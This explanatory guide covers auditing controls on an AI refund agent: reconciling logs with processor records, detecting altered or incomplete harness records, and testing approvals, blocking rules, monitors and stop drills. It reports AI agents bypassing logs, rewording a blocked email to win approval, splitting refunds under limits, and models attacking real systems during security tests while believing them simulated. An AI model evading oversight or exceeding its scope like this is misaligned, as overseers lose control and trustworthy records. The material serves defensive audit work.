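A second writer is a system outside the agent and its harness that keeps its own record of the same actions. In the refund case it is the payment processor, which keeps records of every payment for its own business. The agent can ask the processor to make a payment but can't edit its records. The harness logs the reference number that the processor returns for each refund, so a program can match the two lists. (The approval tickets don't contain this number, so a person still has to match those.)

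The auditor reconciles the log with the processor's list in both directions. Tracing refunds from the log to the processor's list tests whether they really happened, which auditors call occurrence. Tracing them from the processor's list to the log tests whether the log is complete.

| Refunds above $500, January to June | Number |
|---|---|
| In the processor's records | 12,400 |
| In the agent log | 12,310 |
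| In both | 12,302 |
| In the processor's records only | 98 |
| In the agent log only | 8 |

The log is missing 98 entries and has 8 extra ones, which makes 106 differences. An auditor who compared only the totals would see a difference of 90, because the extra entries offset 8 of the missing ones, and might look for only 90 missing entries.

Before accepting any of these differences, the auditor searches the full lists, including refunds of $500 or less and those from the days just outside the period. A refund might appear as $505 in one list and $495 in the other, or be recorded just before midnight in one and just after midnight in the other. In this case, neither explains any of the 106 differences.

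The 98 refunds that appear only in the processor's records are payments that the retailer made but that are missing from the log. The harness may have crashed after paying but before writing the entry, or the agent may have found a way to pay that bypassed the log. A person could also have used the agent's credential, which would put the refund outside R-1 because R-1 covers only refunds that the agent pays. The auditor keeps each refund in the population until a record shows that a person sent it, and tests all 98 for approval when evaluating exceptions.

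The 8 refunds that appear only in the log apparently never reached the customers. One possible cause is that the harness wrote its entry when it sent the request, and the processor then declined the payment. R-1 requires approval before payment, so refunds that were never paid don't belong in the population. The auditor still has to check that the money did not go out another way, such as by bank transfer. If it did, the processor's records would also be incomplete. Either way, the auditor should tell the retailer about the 8 refunds, because the agent may have told those customers to expect money.

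The processor's list of 12,400 therefore becomes the population. It records the event that R-1 is about, which is payment, and its writer is independent of the agent. It also gives the 98 unlogged refunds a chance of selection. Combining the two lists would produce 12,408 refunds, 8 of which never took place. (The earlier calculation of the 5% tolerable rate used 12,262 refunds because the auditor takes 138 out of the list before drawing the random sample.)

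When two sources disagree, AS 1105 requires the auditor to resolve the matter and consider its effect on the rest of the audit. Here, the auditor can no longer rely on the agent log alone for any other test that needs a complete list. The auditor should also report the gap as a record-keeping problem, even if a supervisor properly approved all 98 refunds.

### Why an intact log can still be incomplete

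The retailer's harness signs each log entry and links the entries in a hash chain. Every entry includes a hash of the one before, so a change to an old entry breaks the links after it. This protects the log's integrity, meaning that entries haven't changed since the harness wrote them, but it doesn't establish that the log is complete.

Zhao and colleagues constructed a case in which an agent's log lacks an email that the mail gateway delivered, yet the log is signed and hash-chained and passes every check. Whoever controls a hash chain can also rewrite the log and recalculate the chain to match. Someone outside the organisation can guard against this by holding a checkpoint, a copy of the latest hash that the auditor later compares with the log, but a checkpoint doesn't help detect a missing entry if the harness never wrote it.

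Zhao and colleagues prove the point by comparing two possible histories. In a refund version of their argument, the agent pays two approved refunds in the first history and logs both. In the second, it also pays a third refund, which nobody approved and which it doesn't log. The log is identical in both histories, including its signatures, hashes and checkpoint, so an auditor who reads only the log has to reach the same verdict in both. "Supported" would be wrong in the second history and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first, so the only safe verdict is "undecidable". An auditor who also has the processor's records can distinguish the two histories, because the third payment appears in those records only in the second.

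The proof assumes that the independent record is accurate and that the organisation can't alter it. It also shows only that such a record is necessary, not that it is sufficient. For example, if the agent can also pay refunds through a second processor, the first processor's list alone can't support a claim about every refund.

### How often the problem goes unnoticed

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang et al., 2026) tested what someone who was not present can learn from an agent's records. It first examined the source code of sixteen agent frameworks, most of them for writing software, and found no record that an outsider could check without trusting the harness. In all sixteen, the harness was the only writer. Only three kept a log that the harness only added to, and one of those included a checksum that the harness calculated itself. A language model made these judgements and had to cite the file and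 line for each. A model from a second company agreed on fifteen of the frameworks and rated the other slightly higher. The survey's human reviewers did not check these judgements.

The researchers then made one harness, a coding tool called aider, write false records and compute a hash chain over them. In 14 runs it left out the model's reply, and in another 14 it added a sentence the model had never produced. All 28 records passed the hash-chain check because the harness had calculated the hashes from the false versions.

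They also found a gap that nobody had planted. SWE-agent, another coding tool, accepts only one tool call at a time. When a model sends several, the harness rejects the reply and prompts the model for a single call, but it records neither the reply nor the rejection. In 19 of the tool's 28 runs with one model, entries were missing for this or one other kind of rejected reply. The harness never carried out the rejected calls, so for R-1 a gap like this would hide attempted payments but not actual ones. It would matter more for a control on what the agent tries to do.

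Dai and colleagues tested whether careful readers notice when a record has been altered. They copied 115 records of coding tasks and, in each copy, either removed an entry, rewrote one, or added one for something that never happened. They refined the changes until a strong model that saw both versions side by side could not pick the altered one significantly more often than chance. Three language models and a human panel then judged individual records without seeing the other version. Three people read each record, and the majority decided.

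| Reader | Altered copies it identified | Unaltered originals it wrongly called altered |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 49% | 5% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49% | 20% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 85% | 42% |
| Human panel | 37% | 10% |

Gemini found the most altered copies, but it also wrongly flagged two in five originals. Omissions were especially hard to detect. When the researchers asked Claude and DeepSeek directly whether aider's records were faithful accounts, neither could tell records with a missing reply from honest ones. Claude called 7 of the 14 records with a missing reply unfaithful, but also 5 of 13 honest ones. DeepSeek called 8 of the 14 unfaithful, and 11 of 14 honest ones. DeepSeek couldn't detect added false sentences either, calling 11 of those 14 records unfaithful, the same number as for the honest ones. Claude called all 14 unfaithful, but when asked only what had happened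 in the run, it quoted the false sentence as the agent's own report in all 14 cases.

The same readers were good at explaining the runs. With the harness's record, the three models correctly named the software fault the agent had been working on in 74% to 91% of runs, compared with 17% or less when they had only the final code. People also did fairly well, with a majority naming the fault in 11 of 14 runs. An auditor can therefore follow a log easily and find its account convincing without noticing that part of it is missing.

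The models also overstated how much of their evidence went beyond the agent's own words. They had to quote the passages behind each answer and label those that rested on more than the agent's account. Claude labeled 87% this way, but a mechanical check found that only 69% qualified. The corresponding figures were 96% and 41% for Gemini, and 94% and 48% for DeepSeek. An AI model's assurance that the records support its answer is therefore not a test of completeness.

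### What an outside ledger found

Dai and colleagues built a separate ledger of what these coding agents did, which the harness could not edit. One component sat between the harness and the model and copied everything that passed between them. Another recorded which programs the agent ran and which files it changed. They then compared the ledger with the harness's own record in both directions, as an auditor would compare a processor's list with an agent log. An entry found only in the ledger pointed to an omission from the record, and an entry found only in the record pointed to an invention or a rewrite.

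In the strictest test, all the rules for this comparison were fixed before the records existed. The test used records from 84 runs of three harnesses with GPT-5.5, a model that had not driven any of the earlier runs, along with altered copies of 66 of those records. The comparison found 64 of the 66 alterations: all 19 inventions, 16 of 17 rewrites and 29 of 30 omissions. The check for inventions and rewrites flagged none of the 84 unaltered records. The check for omissions reported gaps in 15 of them, but these gaps were real, because SWE-agent had again dropped rejected calls.

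An earlier test, on 115 records from another model's runs, shows why it matters to set the rules in advance. The comparison found 109 alterations. But a harness legitimately writes some text of its own, which the rules have to exempt. With only the exemptions the researchers had named beforehand, the comparison also flagged 37 of the 115 unaltered records. After they read the records and added exemptions, it flagged 1. An auditor who keeps adding exemptions until the differences disappear may also exempt real alterations.

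The researchers also tested their ledger by giving a model the rules and asking it to add false entries that the comparison would miss. All 65 attempts with newly written text failed, but all 35 that repeated a genuine sentence from the same record succeeded, because the original rules checked only whether the ledger contained the sentence, not how many times. A stricter version, which let each ledger entry match only once, caught all 50 attempts in a second round, but it also flagged 2 of 21 unaltered records from one harness. The same weakness could affect R-1. If the matching program lets one log entry match several payments, a duplicate refund will look as though the harness logged it.

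In another test, the harness gave the model a false test result and wrote the same result in its record. The copy of the model's messages therefore matched the record, and comparing the two showed nothing wrong. The other half of the ledger revealed the discrepancy in all 11 runs in which the harness had a failing result to falsify, because it had logged that the test program ended with an error. For refunds, the equivalent is to compare the agent log with actual payments as well as with the model's messages, since the log and messages can both show a $600 refund when the processor paid $900.

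These results come from a small experiment with five harnesses and fourteen coding tasks, each lasting at most seven minutes. The researchers made most of the alterations themselves, and the experiment didn't include a refund agent. The ledger also can't detect some changes. The last tool output of a run never goes back to the model, so the copied messages don't contain it, and one of the two missed alterations was to such an output. The check for inventions doesn't cover instructions that the harness itself writes.

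The method also assumes that whoever runs the ledger is honest. To test the ledger, Dai and colleagues obtained the model provider's own copies of all 708 model calls from the 84 runs, and every one matched. If no outside party holds such copies, an operator could rewrite both the record and the ledger. The refund case is stronger because the processor is a separate company, as long as its list reaches the auditor unaltered.

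### When no second writer exists

Suppose an agent also adds notes to customer accounts, and only its harness logs them. The auditor should first look for records kept for other purposes. The database may keep its own history of changes, the cloud provider may log each connection, and the model provider may have stored the agent's requests. A database history that the retailer's engineers can edit is weaker evidence than the processor's list, but it may still be outside the control of the agent and its harness. A stored request shows the instructions the model sent to the harness, but not whether the harness carried them out.

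If the auditor finds nothing suitable, they can narrow the claim from "every note that the agent added complied with the policy" to "every note in the agent's log complied with the policy". The auditor can settle the narrower claim from the records, but it doesn't cover any note that the harness failed to log. The narrower wording therefore has to appear wherever the result does, including in any summary the retailer gives its board or customers. Sometimes the auditor only needs to narrow the period. If the database's history starts on 1 March, the auditor can test completeness from March to June but not for January and February.

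A narrower claim, like the other criteria, has to be settled before testing begins. If the auditor discovers during testing that no second record exists, they should keep the original claim and report a scope limitation, which is a statement that they could not obtain the evidence needed for part of the conclusion. The statement should be specific, such as, "We could not establish whether the agent log contains every note added from January to June, because no record outside the harness covers those notes." It should also identify the record that would have resolved the question.

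An incomplete log can still disprove the claim that every note complied, because one confirmed breach is enough. If the auditor finds that 2% of logged notes broke the policy, however, the rate for all notes could be higher or lower, depending on how many are missing and what they contain. A larger sample from the log would give a more precise rate for the logged notes only.

For the next period, the retailer can create the missing record. Zhao and colleagues recommend sending important actions through a component that the agent doesn't control and that keeps its own log. The retailer could, for example, route every account note through a gateway run by another team, and remove the agent's direct access to the database so that the agent can't bypass the gateway. The gateway has to be running before the period starts, because it can't record notes that the agent has already added.

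## Choosing how to test each kind of control

Once the auditor has a complete population, the auditor decides how to test the control. R-1 creates a ticket whenever a supervisor uses it, so the auditor can read the tickets. An emergency stop that nobody has ever needed leaves no records, so the auditor has to try it.

### Four procedures

The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the standard for auditing a listed company's internal control over financial reporting, lists four ways to test a control, in order of the evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most. The standard applies to R-1 only by analogy, but the order still makes sense.

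1. Inquiry means asking people how the control works. A supervisor might explain that she reads the customer's order history before she approves a refund. Her answer shows how she understands R-1, and can lead the auditor to weak points such as weekend cover.
2. Observation means watching the control at work. It shows what the supervisor did that afternoon, when she knew an auditor was watching.
3. Inspection means reading the records that the control left. In July the auditor can still inspect tickets from February, but a ticket is only as reliable as the people and systems that could write or edit it.
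4. Reperformance means doing the control's work again and comparing the results. If a rule refuses refunds on orders more than 90 days old, the auditor works out the age of each order and checks whether the rule gave the right answer. This can reveal errors that left a perfectly tidy record.

According to the PCAOB, inquiry alone is not enough to support a conclusion that a control is effective. People tend to describe the procedure they learned, and may not know what happens on other shifts. An auditor needs less evidence to accept an admission that a control failed. If a supervisor says her team stopped approving refunds in March, a few refunds paid in April may be enough to confirm it.

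Asking the agent whether it obtained approval is also only inquiry. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reported that Claude models had broken into three organisations' real systems during security tests, and that Claude had mostly believed the targets were simulated. In a later assessment, Anthropic acknowledged that it should not have made such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. Further experiments suggested that the models had interpreted the evidence in ways that favoured continuing the task.

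Under AS 2201, an auditor also cannot infer that a control works from the absence of errors, and has to test the control directly. The retailer therefore cannot show that R-1 works by pointing out that no customer received a wrong refund. The agent may have proposed sensible refunds for six months while nobody checked them.

### Following one refund from request to payment

Before testing operation, the auditor checks the design with a walkthrough, which follows one transaction from its start to its final record through the same documents and systems that the staff use. For a $742 refund, the auditor would:

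1. Find the customer's message and the agent's response to it.
2. Read the approval request that reached the ticket system.
3. Look at the supervisor's screen and ask what she would do if the amount seemed wrong.
4. Ask an engineer to show what makes the harness wait for approval before it pays.
5. Obtain the processor's record of the payment.

The fourth step is easy to skip because the refund has a ticket and everything appears to have worked. But if the harness pays as soon as the agent reports that approval has arrived, the payment depends on the model having read the ticket correctly. In that case R-1 has a design weakness that an auditor would not find by testing one successful refund.

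The PCAOB also recommends questions that go beyond the single transaction. The auditor might ask what happens when the ticket system is down or a supervisor rejects a request. Following a rejected request is also useful. Nian and colleagues describe a policy check that blocked an agent from sending an email. The agent then changed the content and got a person's approval on the second attempt. If the log omits the blocked attempt, the auditor can't tell whether the agent corrected a mistake or got around the check. A refund agent might respond to a rejection by splitting the refund to stay below R-1's limit.

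A walkthrough is usually enough to evaluate a control's design. The PCAOB accepts that it may also be enough to test operating effectiveness, depending on the risk. It would not be enough for R-1, which different people perform thousands of times.

### Records for each kind of control

| Control | Records to request | Where the test starts |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Access settings and their history, the agent's tool calls | Everything the agent can reach |
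| Human approval | Tickets with their edit history, payments, the list of approvers, the approval screen | Actions that needed approval |
| Blocking rule | The rule and its settings, completed actions, blocked attempts | Actions the rule should stop |
| Monitoring | Alert settings, alerts, notes on what staff did about them | Events known from another source |
| Stop function | The written procedure, the duty rota, logs of earlier stops | An instruction to stop |
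| Change approval | Deployment history, change tickets, notices from the model provider | Changes that took effect |

### Permissions

The auditor compares what the agent may do with what its work requires. In the email case from Zhao and colleagues, the agent's settings let it write to any address, although its task involved only one outside lawyer. The refund agent needs to read orders and issue refunds. If its credential also lets it change customers' bank details, the retailer has granted too much access. The agent's tool calls help show what it needs, but a permission it used only once may still be necessary.

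Many companies regularly review who has access to their systems. *Artificial Intelligence*, guidance from the accounting firm BDO, advises auditors to check whether these reviews cover agents. An agent may come built into the company's software, work through the software's screens as an employee would, or connect to the software directly. A review that lists only employees would miss all three kinds of agent.

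Software can flag permissions that look excessive, but it can't replace this comparison. Zhao and colleagues ran several detection methods on 1,187 agent configurations from six sources. A set of five rules scored 0.654 on a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both misses and false alarms. Flagging every configuration scored 0.601 and did slightly better than the rules on two of the sources.

Settings show only what the system is supposed to allow, so the auditor also attempts a forbidden action. For example, the auditor might try to change the bank details on a test account, then confirm that the system refused and the details did not change. The auditor has to send the request directly to the system with the agent's credential. A common mistake is to ask the agent in a chat instead. If the model declines, the request never reaches the permission check.

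### Human approval

For each payment, the auditor finds the ticket and checks the approver, the time and the approved details against the criteria. The ticket system and the payment processor have separate clocks, so the recorded order can be wrong when approval and payment are close together. If the ticket system's clock is three minutes slow, a supervisor who approves a refund two minutes after payment will seem to have approved it a minute before.

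A perfect match doesn't show that the supervisor considered the request. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) points out that if approvals are a formality, an agent has more autonomy in practice than its policy allows. It recommends checking how long approvals take, how often reviewers edit or reject proposals, what their screens show, and the quality of a sample of reviews.

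There is good reason to look. The software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review when they were short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files, and found that user review had contributed to 105 of them. In 80, users had let the tool approve actions automatically. In 31, the prompt had shown a command without its effect on the files. (Some reports belonged to both groups.)

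None of these signs is conclusive. In *Habituation at the Gate* (2026), a study of people reviewing code written by agents, approvals rose while reviewers' comments fell by 28%. The time to approval increased, but the best explanation was that code waited longer in the queue and reviewers spent less time on it. The auditor should therefore measure review time from when the supervisor opened the ticket, if the system records that. The study also couldn't rule out that reviewers had good reason to trust the agents more. Similarly, a supervisor who never rejects a refund may be careless or may be seeing only reasonable requests.

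The auditor should also obtain the approval screen as it looked during the audit period. In the experiment in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), most of the drop in unsafe approvals came from showing reviewers the relevant evidence. Explaining the action's consequence as well was associated with a further drop, though its size was very uncertain. Reviewers who saw the explanation also approved slightly fewer harmless requests, so a high rejection rate doesn't prove good judgement.

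If the screen shows only the agent's summary of the customer's request, the supervisor is relying on the agent that R-1 is meant to check. BDO cites a similar distinction from COSO, which publishes a widely used framework for internal control. Under COSO's definition, managers rely on AI when they depend on its output without sufficiently repeating the work or checking it independently.

A more direct test is to send supervisors a few proposals with deliberate errors, such as a payee who didn't place the order, and block the payments before they take effect. This can distinguish careless supervisors from those who have had nothing to reject. R-1 does not require careful thought, so the auditor would report a poor result as a weakness in R-1's design.

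### Blocking rules

Suppose the retailer's payment system is set to refuse any refund above $5,000. The processor's records are a better place to start testing this rule than a log of 400 blocked refunds, which the retailer may offer as proof that the rule works. Any completed refund above $5,000 in the processor's records got past the rule.

If there are no such payments, perhaps nobody tried to make one. The auditor therefore submits test refunds of exactly $5,000 and $5,000.01, and tries unusual inputs such as an amount in another currency. The PCAOB gives the example of an automated control designed on the assumption that a file would contain only positive amounts. The control would stop being effective once negative amounts appeared.

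The auditor repeats these tests on every path to a payment, including the agent's normal refund tool, sub-agents, automatic retries and the staff console for manual refunds. A filter that works on one path can be off on another. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes such a case.

### Monitoring

To test an alert, the auditor starts with events that should have triggered it. For refunds, these events appear in the processor's records. The auditor then checks, for each event, whether an alert went out, who received it, and what that person did.

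The incidents at Anthropic show why known events are useful for testing a search. Anthropic first searched about 141,000 test transcripts but missed a set that also had internet access, and it later found a fourth incident in that set. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found all four known incidents again, which is some evidence that the scan would have found others like them.

Anthropic also tested several monitors against the first three incidents. One type, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the most worrying incident because the reasoning led it to treat the environment as simulated. An auditor testing a refund monitor should likewise include cases where the agent gave a convincing but false explanation, such as that the customer had already returned the goods.

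An alert also has to lead to action. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes automated monitors that correctly flagged flawed training environments. In some cases, human reviewers dismissed the warnings as false positives, and the environments stayed in use longer than they should have. For each known event, the auditor therefore checks the reason staff gave for closing the alert against the underlying records, rather than relying on a ticket marked "resolved".

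### The stop function

The usual test is a timed drill. The auditor, or someone at the retailer, gives the instruction to stop the agent without telling the staff on duty beforehand, and records when each step happens. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* suggests measures for handing control from an agent to a person that also suit a drill, including the time until somebody acknowledges the call, the time until a competent person has control, and the actions the agent takes in between.

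Suppose the instruction to stop an agent goes out at 10:00. The engineer on duty acknowledges it at 10:04 and switches off the agent at 10:09, when the dashboard changes to "stopped". But three refunds were already queued, and the processor pays the last of them at 10:11. The stop took 11 minutes, though an auditor who relied on the dashboard would have recorded 9. The auditor should also check that sub-agents have stopped and that nobody can restart the agent without permission.

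The test should cover the person on duty as well as the button, because that person has to know the button exists, have access to it, and be willing to use it. A drill at 3 a.m. on a Sunday may give a different result from one on a weekday morning when the whole engineering team is at work. The retailer should also set the longest acceptable time in advance, since the agent could issue three refunds or several hundred in 11 minutes.

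### Change approval

The auditor starts from the changes that took effect, not from the change tickets, and checks that each one was approved before it went live. The deployment system usually keeps its own history of what went live and when.

A change to an agent may involve no new code. The retailer might edit the agent's instructions, switch models, add a tool or raise a limit, but some companies' change procedures cover only code. The model provider may also make changes. In *How Auditing Agentic AI Is Different*, Farao warns that a silent update can break a control that worked before. He claims this has already happened to some organisations but names none. The auditor can ask whether the retailer fixes the model version in its settings, and compare those settings with the version given in the provider's responses.

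If a language model enforces a rule, even a small edit to the rule's wording changes the control. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) tested four models that judge whether an agent behaved safely. In one case, an agent refused a clearly illegal request, and a judge called its behaviour unsafe in the original run and in three reruns. When the researchers moved an irrelevant exception to the front of the policy, the verdict changed to safe. In clear cases, rewording that kept the meaning had a statistically significant effect on the verdicts of all four models, estimated at between 2.7% and 3.7% for three of them and 21.5% for the fourth.

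### When one test is enough

The $5,000 limit is a deterministic rule, meaning that it always gives the same result for the same input and settings. If the code refuses a refund of $5,000.01 today, it will refuse an identical one tomorrow unless somebody changes the code or a setting that it uses. The auditor can therefore test each path once, including the values on either side of the limit, provided that the retailer controls changes to the rule. The settings need the same protection as the code. The PCAOB's example is an interest calculation that depends on a table of rates, which could go wrong if someone altered the table but not the program. (Whether the auditor can rely on a test from an earlier period is a separate question.)

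One test is not enough for a filter that is itself a language model, because the same input may give different results even with settings that should prevent this. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) ran the same evaluation twice with the models set to always pick the likeliest next word. At most one response in 100 was identical across the two runs, and the models' ranking by number of unsafe answers changed. Most responses started the same way and diverged after a few hundred characters. The likely cause is rounding, which varies with the order in which the computer adds numbers. That order can depend on which other requests the computer is handling, and a tiny difference can change one word and then everything after it.

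A verdict on a fixed text can also vary between runs. In *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026), a model compared pairs of answers, and 21.2% of its results on individual prompts changed when the researchers reran the same test. The overall score moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 percentage points, so many verdicts can change even when the average is stable. The study covered one benchmark and one pair of models, and the rate could be quite different for a filter that simply blocks or allows, so the auditor has to measure that filter's rate.

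Suppose the auditor sends a forbidden request to such a filter 20 times, and the filter blocks it every time. If the filter lets through a proportion *p* of these requests, the chance of 20 blocks in a row is (1 − *p*)<sup>20</sup>. This chance falls to 5% when *p* is 1 − 0.05<sup>1/20</sup>, or 0.139. So, at 95% confidence, the filter could still let through up to 13.9% of these requests. A filter that missed one request in ten would block all 20 about 12% of the time.

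Farao recommends 30 to 100 runs of each scenario. If the filter blocks every request, its true failure rate could still be as high as 9.5% after 30 runs or 3.0% after 100. These figures assume that the runs are independent. If the harness saves the filter's first answer and reuses it, 100 runs provide no more evidence than one.

The calculation also applies only to the request the auditor chose. In normal use, requests vary in wording, length and language. A filter might block every forbidden request in English but none in Spanish. An auditor who tested it 1,000 times in English would find no failures and calculate an upper limit of about 0.3% on its failure rate. If 15% of the forbidden requests it receives in use are in Spanish, its real failure rate is 15%. Testing a variety of requests makes such a gap easier to find, but it gives a failure rate for real use only if the requests are a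 random sample of those the filter receives.

*EvalDetectBench* (2026) cautions that models may also behave differently when they recognise a test. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites other 2026 research in which models' remarks about being tested had little effect on their behaviour, but the auditor still needs production records as well as test results.

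### Challenge tests on live systems

Several of these tests try to make something go wrong, so they can do real damage if the control fails or the test reaches a system the auditor didn't intend to test.

Anthropic's security tests did such damage after a misconfiguration left the test machines connected to the internet. The company and its testing partner thought the machines had no internet access, and the models were told so in their instructions. In the three incidents Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, models looking for a fictional target attacked real organisations. The earliest incident dated from April, but Anthropic found all three only when it reviewed old transcripts in July. The two organisations it had managed to reach by then hadn't noticed the attacks. Anthropic concluded that checking every route to the internet beforehand and monitoring the tests as they ran would have helped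 reveal the problem sooner.

An audit's first safeguard is written permission from someone at the retailer who has the power to give it. It should specify the systems, the permitted actions, the dates and the largest amount of money at risk. The retailer can't authorise an attack on another company's systems, so a test that affects the payment processor needs the processor's consent too.

The targets must also be isolated. A refund test can use an invented customer and the retailer's own bank account, so that if a payment wrongly goes through, the money stays with the retailer. Where possible, the auditor works on a copy of the system that can't reach real customers, and confirms this by trying to reach something outside it. Anthropic now asks outside testers to verify isolation before every evaluation. It also asks them to phrase limits as instructions, such as "You should not access the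 internet", rather than as claims about the environment that may be false.

A named person has to watch the test and be able to stop it. That person needs the access to do so, a phone number for the processor, and clear conditions for ending the test, such as any payment to an account that isn't on the list. Anthropic also recommends an automatic monitor that alerts a person and ends the exercise if the model goes beyond the agreed scope. The agent needs a way to abort its task as well. In the fourth incident, according to Anthropic, the model broke into outside systems after it had been unable to do so.

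Afterwards, the auditor reverses any test payments, restores the settings, and gives the retailer a list of the payments' reference numbers. Without that list, the next auditor might count the test payments as real refunds that nobody approved.

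## Selecting items: risk-based choices and random samples

At ten minutes a ticket, a person would need more than 2,000 hours to check all 12,400 refunds against R-1. Financial auditors faced the same problem early in the twentieth century. Many had checked every transaction until American companies grew too large for that, according to *Audit Sampling* (1992), a guide from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. They began examining only a selection, and the auditor of R-1 does the same, choosing some refunds because something about them suggests a problem and drawing others at random.

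### Why the auditor needs both

Only 40 of the 12,400 refunds were above $10,000. If the auditor drew 93 refunds at random (a sample size worked out below), the sample would have about a 74% chance of including none of those 40. In that case, the auditor would not have checked any of the payments on which the retailer could lose the most.

Random samples also tend to miss rare failures. Suppose ten refunds had gone to an employee's bank account. A random sample of 93 would have only about a 7% chance of including any of them, but an auditor who compared the payees with the payroll might find all ten in an afternoon.

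However, the refunds the auditor chose don't show how often R-1 failed among the rest. If all 40 of the largest refunds had valid approvals, the supervisors may have taken more care over a $12,000 refund than a $600 one. If half of the 40 had no approval, the rate for all refunds could still be different, because large refunds may wait in a separate queue. A random sample can support a conclusion about the overall rate because every refund had a known chance of selection.

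The PCAOB makes a similar distinction for accounts. Auditors often know that some transactions are more likely to contain errors, and they use that knowledge to plan their work. Sampling is especially useful for the other transactions, which they usually know nothing special about.

Refunds chosen for their risk would be enough to disprove a claim that every refund had a valid approval, because a single deviation contradicts that claim under the rule from Zhao and colleagues. But R-1's criterion is a deviation rate of no more than 5%, and only the random sample can support a conclusion about that rate.

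### Choosing refunds by risk

The auditor looks for circumstances in which R-1 is more likely to fail or a failure would do more harm. To decide where to look, the auditor uses the walkthrough, earlier incidents and conversations with staff.

| Sign of risk | Why it matters for R-1 | A definition the auditor could write down |
|---|---|---|
| Large amount | One failure costs more | Refunds above $10,000 |
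| New tool | Nobody may have connected the approval step to it | Refunds in the first two weeks after the agent received the tool |
| Failed call | A retry may skip the approval or pay twice | Refunds for which an earlier request returned an error |
| Odd hours | Few approvers are on duty | Refunds paid between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. |
| Edited request | The supervisor may have approved something different | Refunds whose ticket changed after the approval |

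Some of these definitions depend on the agent log. The processor's list doesn't show which requests the harness had to repeat, so the auditor can't tell whether any of the 98 unlogged refunds followed a failed call. That is one reason to examine all 98. Another is that the harness may have skipped their approvals too.

The auditor writes down the definitions, with their thresholds and the reasons for them, before opening any tickets. Anyone with the same file can then repeat the search, for example for refunds paid between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m. An auditor who browses through refunds until something looks wrong can't say afterwards how thorough the search was. As with the criteria, setting the thresholds early also stops anyone from changing them to suit the results.

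The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), which regulates financial auditors in the UK, examined the methods of seven large firms and some of their audit files. The FRC's *Thematic Review Audit Sampling* found that all seven firms let their teams pick important items before sampling the rest, but that the teams rarely recorded why they had picked them. When they did give a reason, it was usually size, such as everything over half of "performance materiality" (a working threshold for errors in the accounts), and they gave little or no explanation for choosing half.

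The auditor can still follow up on an unexpected finding. If the auditor finds a shared password mentioned in one ticket, it makes sense to look for other approvals under that account. The auditor adds this search to the worksheet with a date and reports that the results came from a lead found during the audit.

### Setting some refunds aside and grouping the rest

The selection then has four steps:

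1. Remove the refunds that the auditor will examine in full. For R-1, these are the 40 above $10,000 and the 98 that the agent log omitted. No refund is in both groups, so 138 come out and 12,262 remain.
2. Divide the remaining refunds into groups with similar risks, such as those paid at night and those paid during the day.
3. Draw refunds at random within each group.
4. Record the results of the full examination and of each group separately.

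The PCAOB describes the first two steps for tests of amounts in accounts, so applying them to a control is an analogy. It tells auditors to examine every item for which they can't justify accepting any sampling risk, and it excludes those items from the sample. In the AICPA's example, a company has bought $2 million of equipment and other assets. Five purchases make up $1.6 million, and 400 smaller ones make up the rest. The auditor can examine the five and then decide how much work the other $400,000 needs.

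Mixing the results can distort the deviation rate. Suppose nobody approved the 98 unlogged refunds but all the others had valid approvals. The auditor examines 138 refunds in full and 93 at random, and finds 98 deviations among 231 refunds. That looks like a deviation rate of 42%, although the true rate across all 12,400 refunds is 0.8%. The results are more useful when the auditor reports them separately, because the board learns that every unlogged refund went out without approval and that the auditor found no deviations in the random sample of the rest.

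An auditor can make the same mistake when combining samples from different groups. Suppose another agent made 10,000 payments, 1,000 of them at night. The auditor draws 50 night payments and 50 day payments, and finds ten deviations at night and one during the day. Pooling the samples gives a deviation rate of 11%. But night payments were a tenth of the total, so the auditor has to weight each rate by its group's share of payments: 0.1 × 20% + 0.9 × 2% = 3.8%.

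For R-1, the simplest plan is to give each group the same share of the random sample as it has of the 12,262 refunds. The auditor can then compare the combined result directly with the 5% tolerable rate. If night refunds seem especially risky, the auditor can draw extra ones and leave them out of the combined result. To reach a separate conclusion about night refunds, or about refunds paid by one version of the agent, the auditor would need a full-sized sample from that group.

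### How many refunds to draw

The calculation starts with a control that is just bad enough to fail. Suppose R-1's true deviation rate is exactly 5%. A refund drawn at random then has a 95% chance of complying, and the chance that *n* refunds all comply is 0.95<sup>*n*</sup>. The auditor wants a sample large enough that such a control would pass by luck no more than 5% of the time. More generally, the auditor sets (1 − tolerable rate)<sup>*n*</sup> equal to the acceptable risk, and takes logarithms of both sides to find *n*:

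> *n* = ln(risk) / ln(1 − tolerable rate)

For R-1, the sample size is ln(0.05) / ln(0.95) = −2.996 / −0.0513 = 58.4, which the auditor rounds up to 59. A control that failed 5% of the time would pass the test 5.1% of the time with 58 refunds and 4.8% of the time with 59.

A sample of 59 supports the 5% limit only if it contains no deviations. If staff properly approved 99% of refunds, there would still be a 45% chance of finding at least one deviation in the sample. The auditor could not then conclude that R-1 was effective, even though its true deviation rate was only 1%. The AICPA calls this the risk of underreliance and recommends a larger sample when the auditor expects some deviations.

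To allow one deviation, the auditor adds the chance of finding exactly one to the chance of finding none, and looks for the smallest *n* that keeps the total within 5%:

> 0.95<sup>*n*</sup> + *n* × 0.05 × 0.95<sup>*n*−1</sup> ≤ 0.05

A sample that allows one deviation needs 93 refunds. If the control failed 5% of the time, the chance of finding no deviations in that sample would be 0.85% and the chance of finding exactly one would be 4.15%, for a total just under 5%. A control that works 99% of the time would pass about 76% of the time, compared with 55% for a sample of 59 that allows no deviations. R-1 depends on people, who are likely to make a few mistakes over thousands of refunds, so 93 is the safer plan. The 34 extra refunds would take less than six hours to read.

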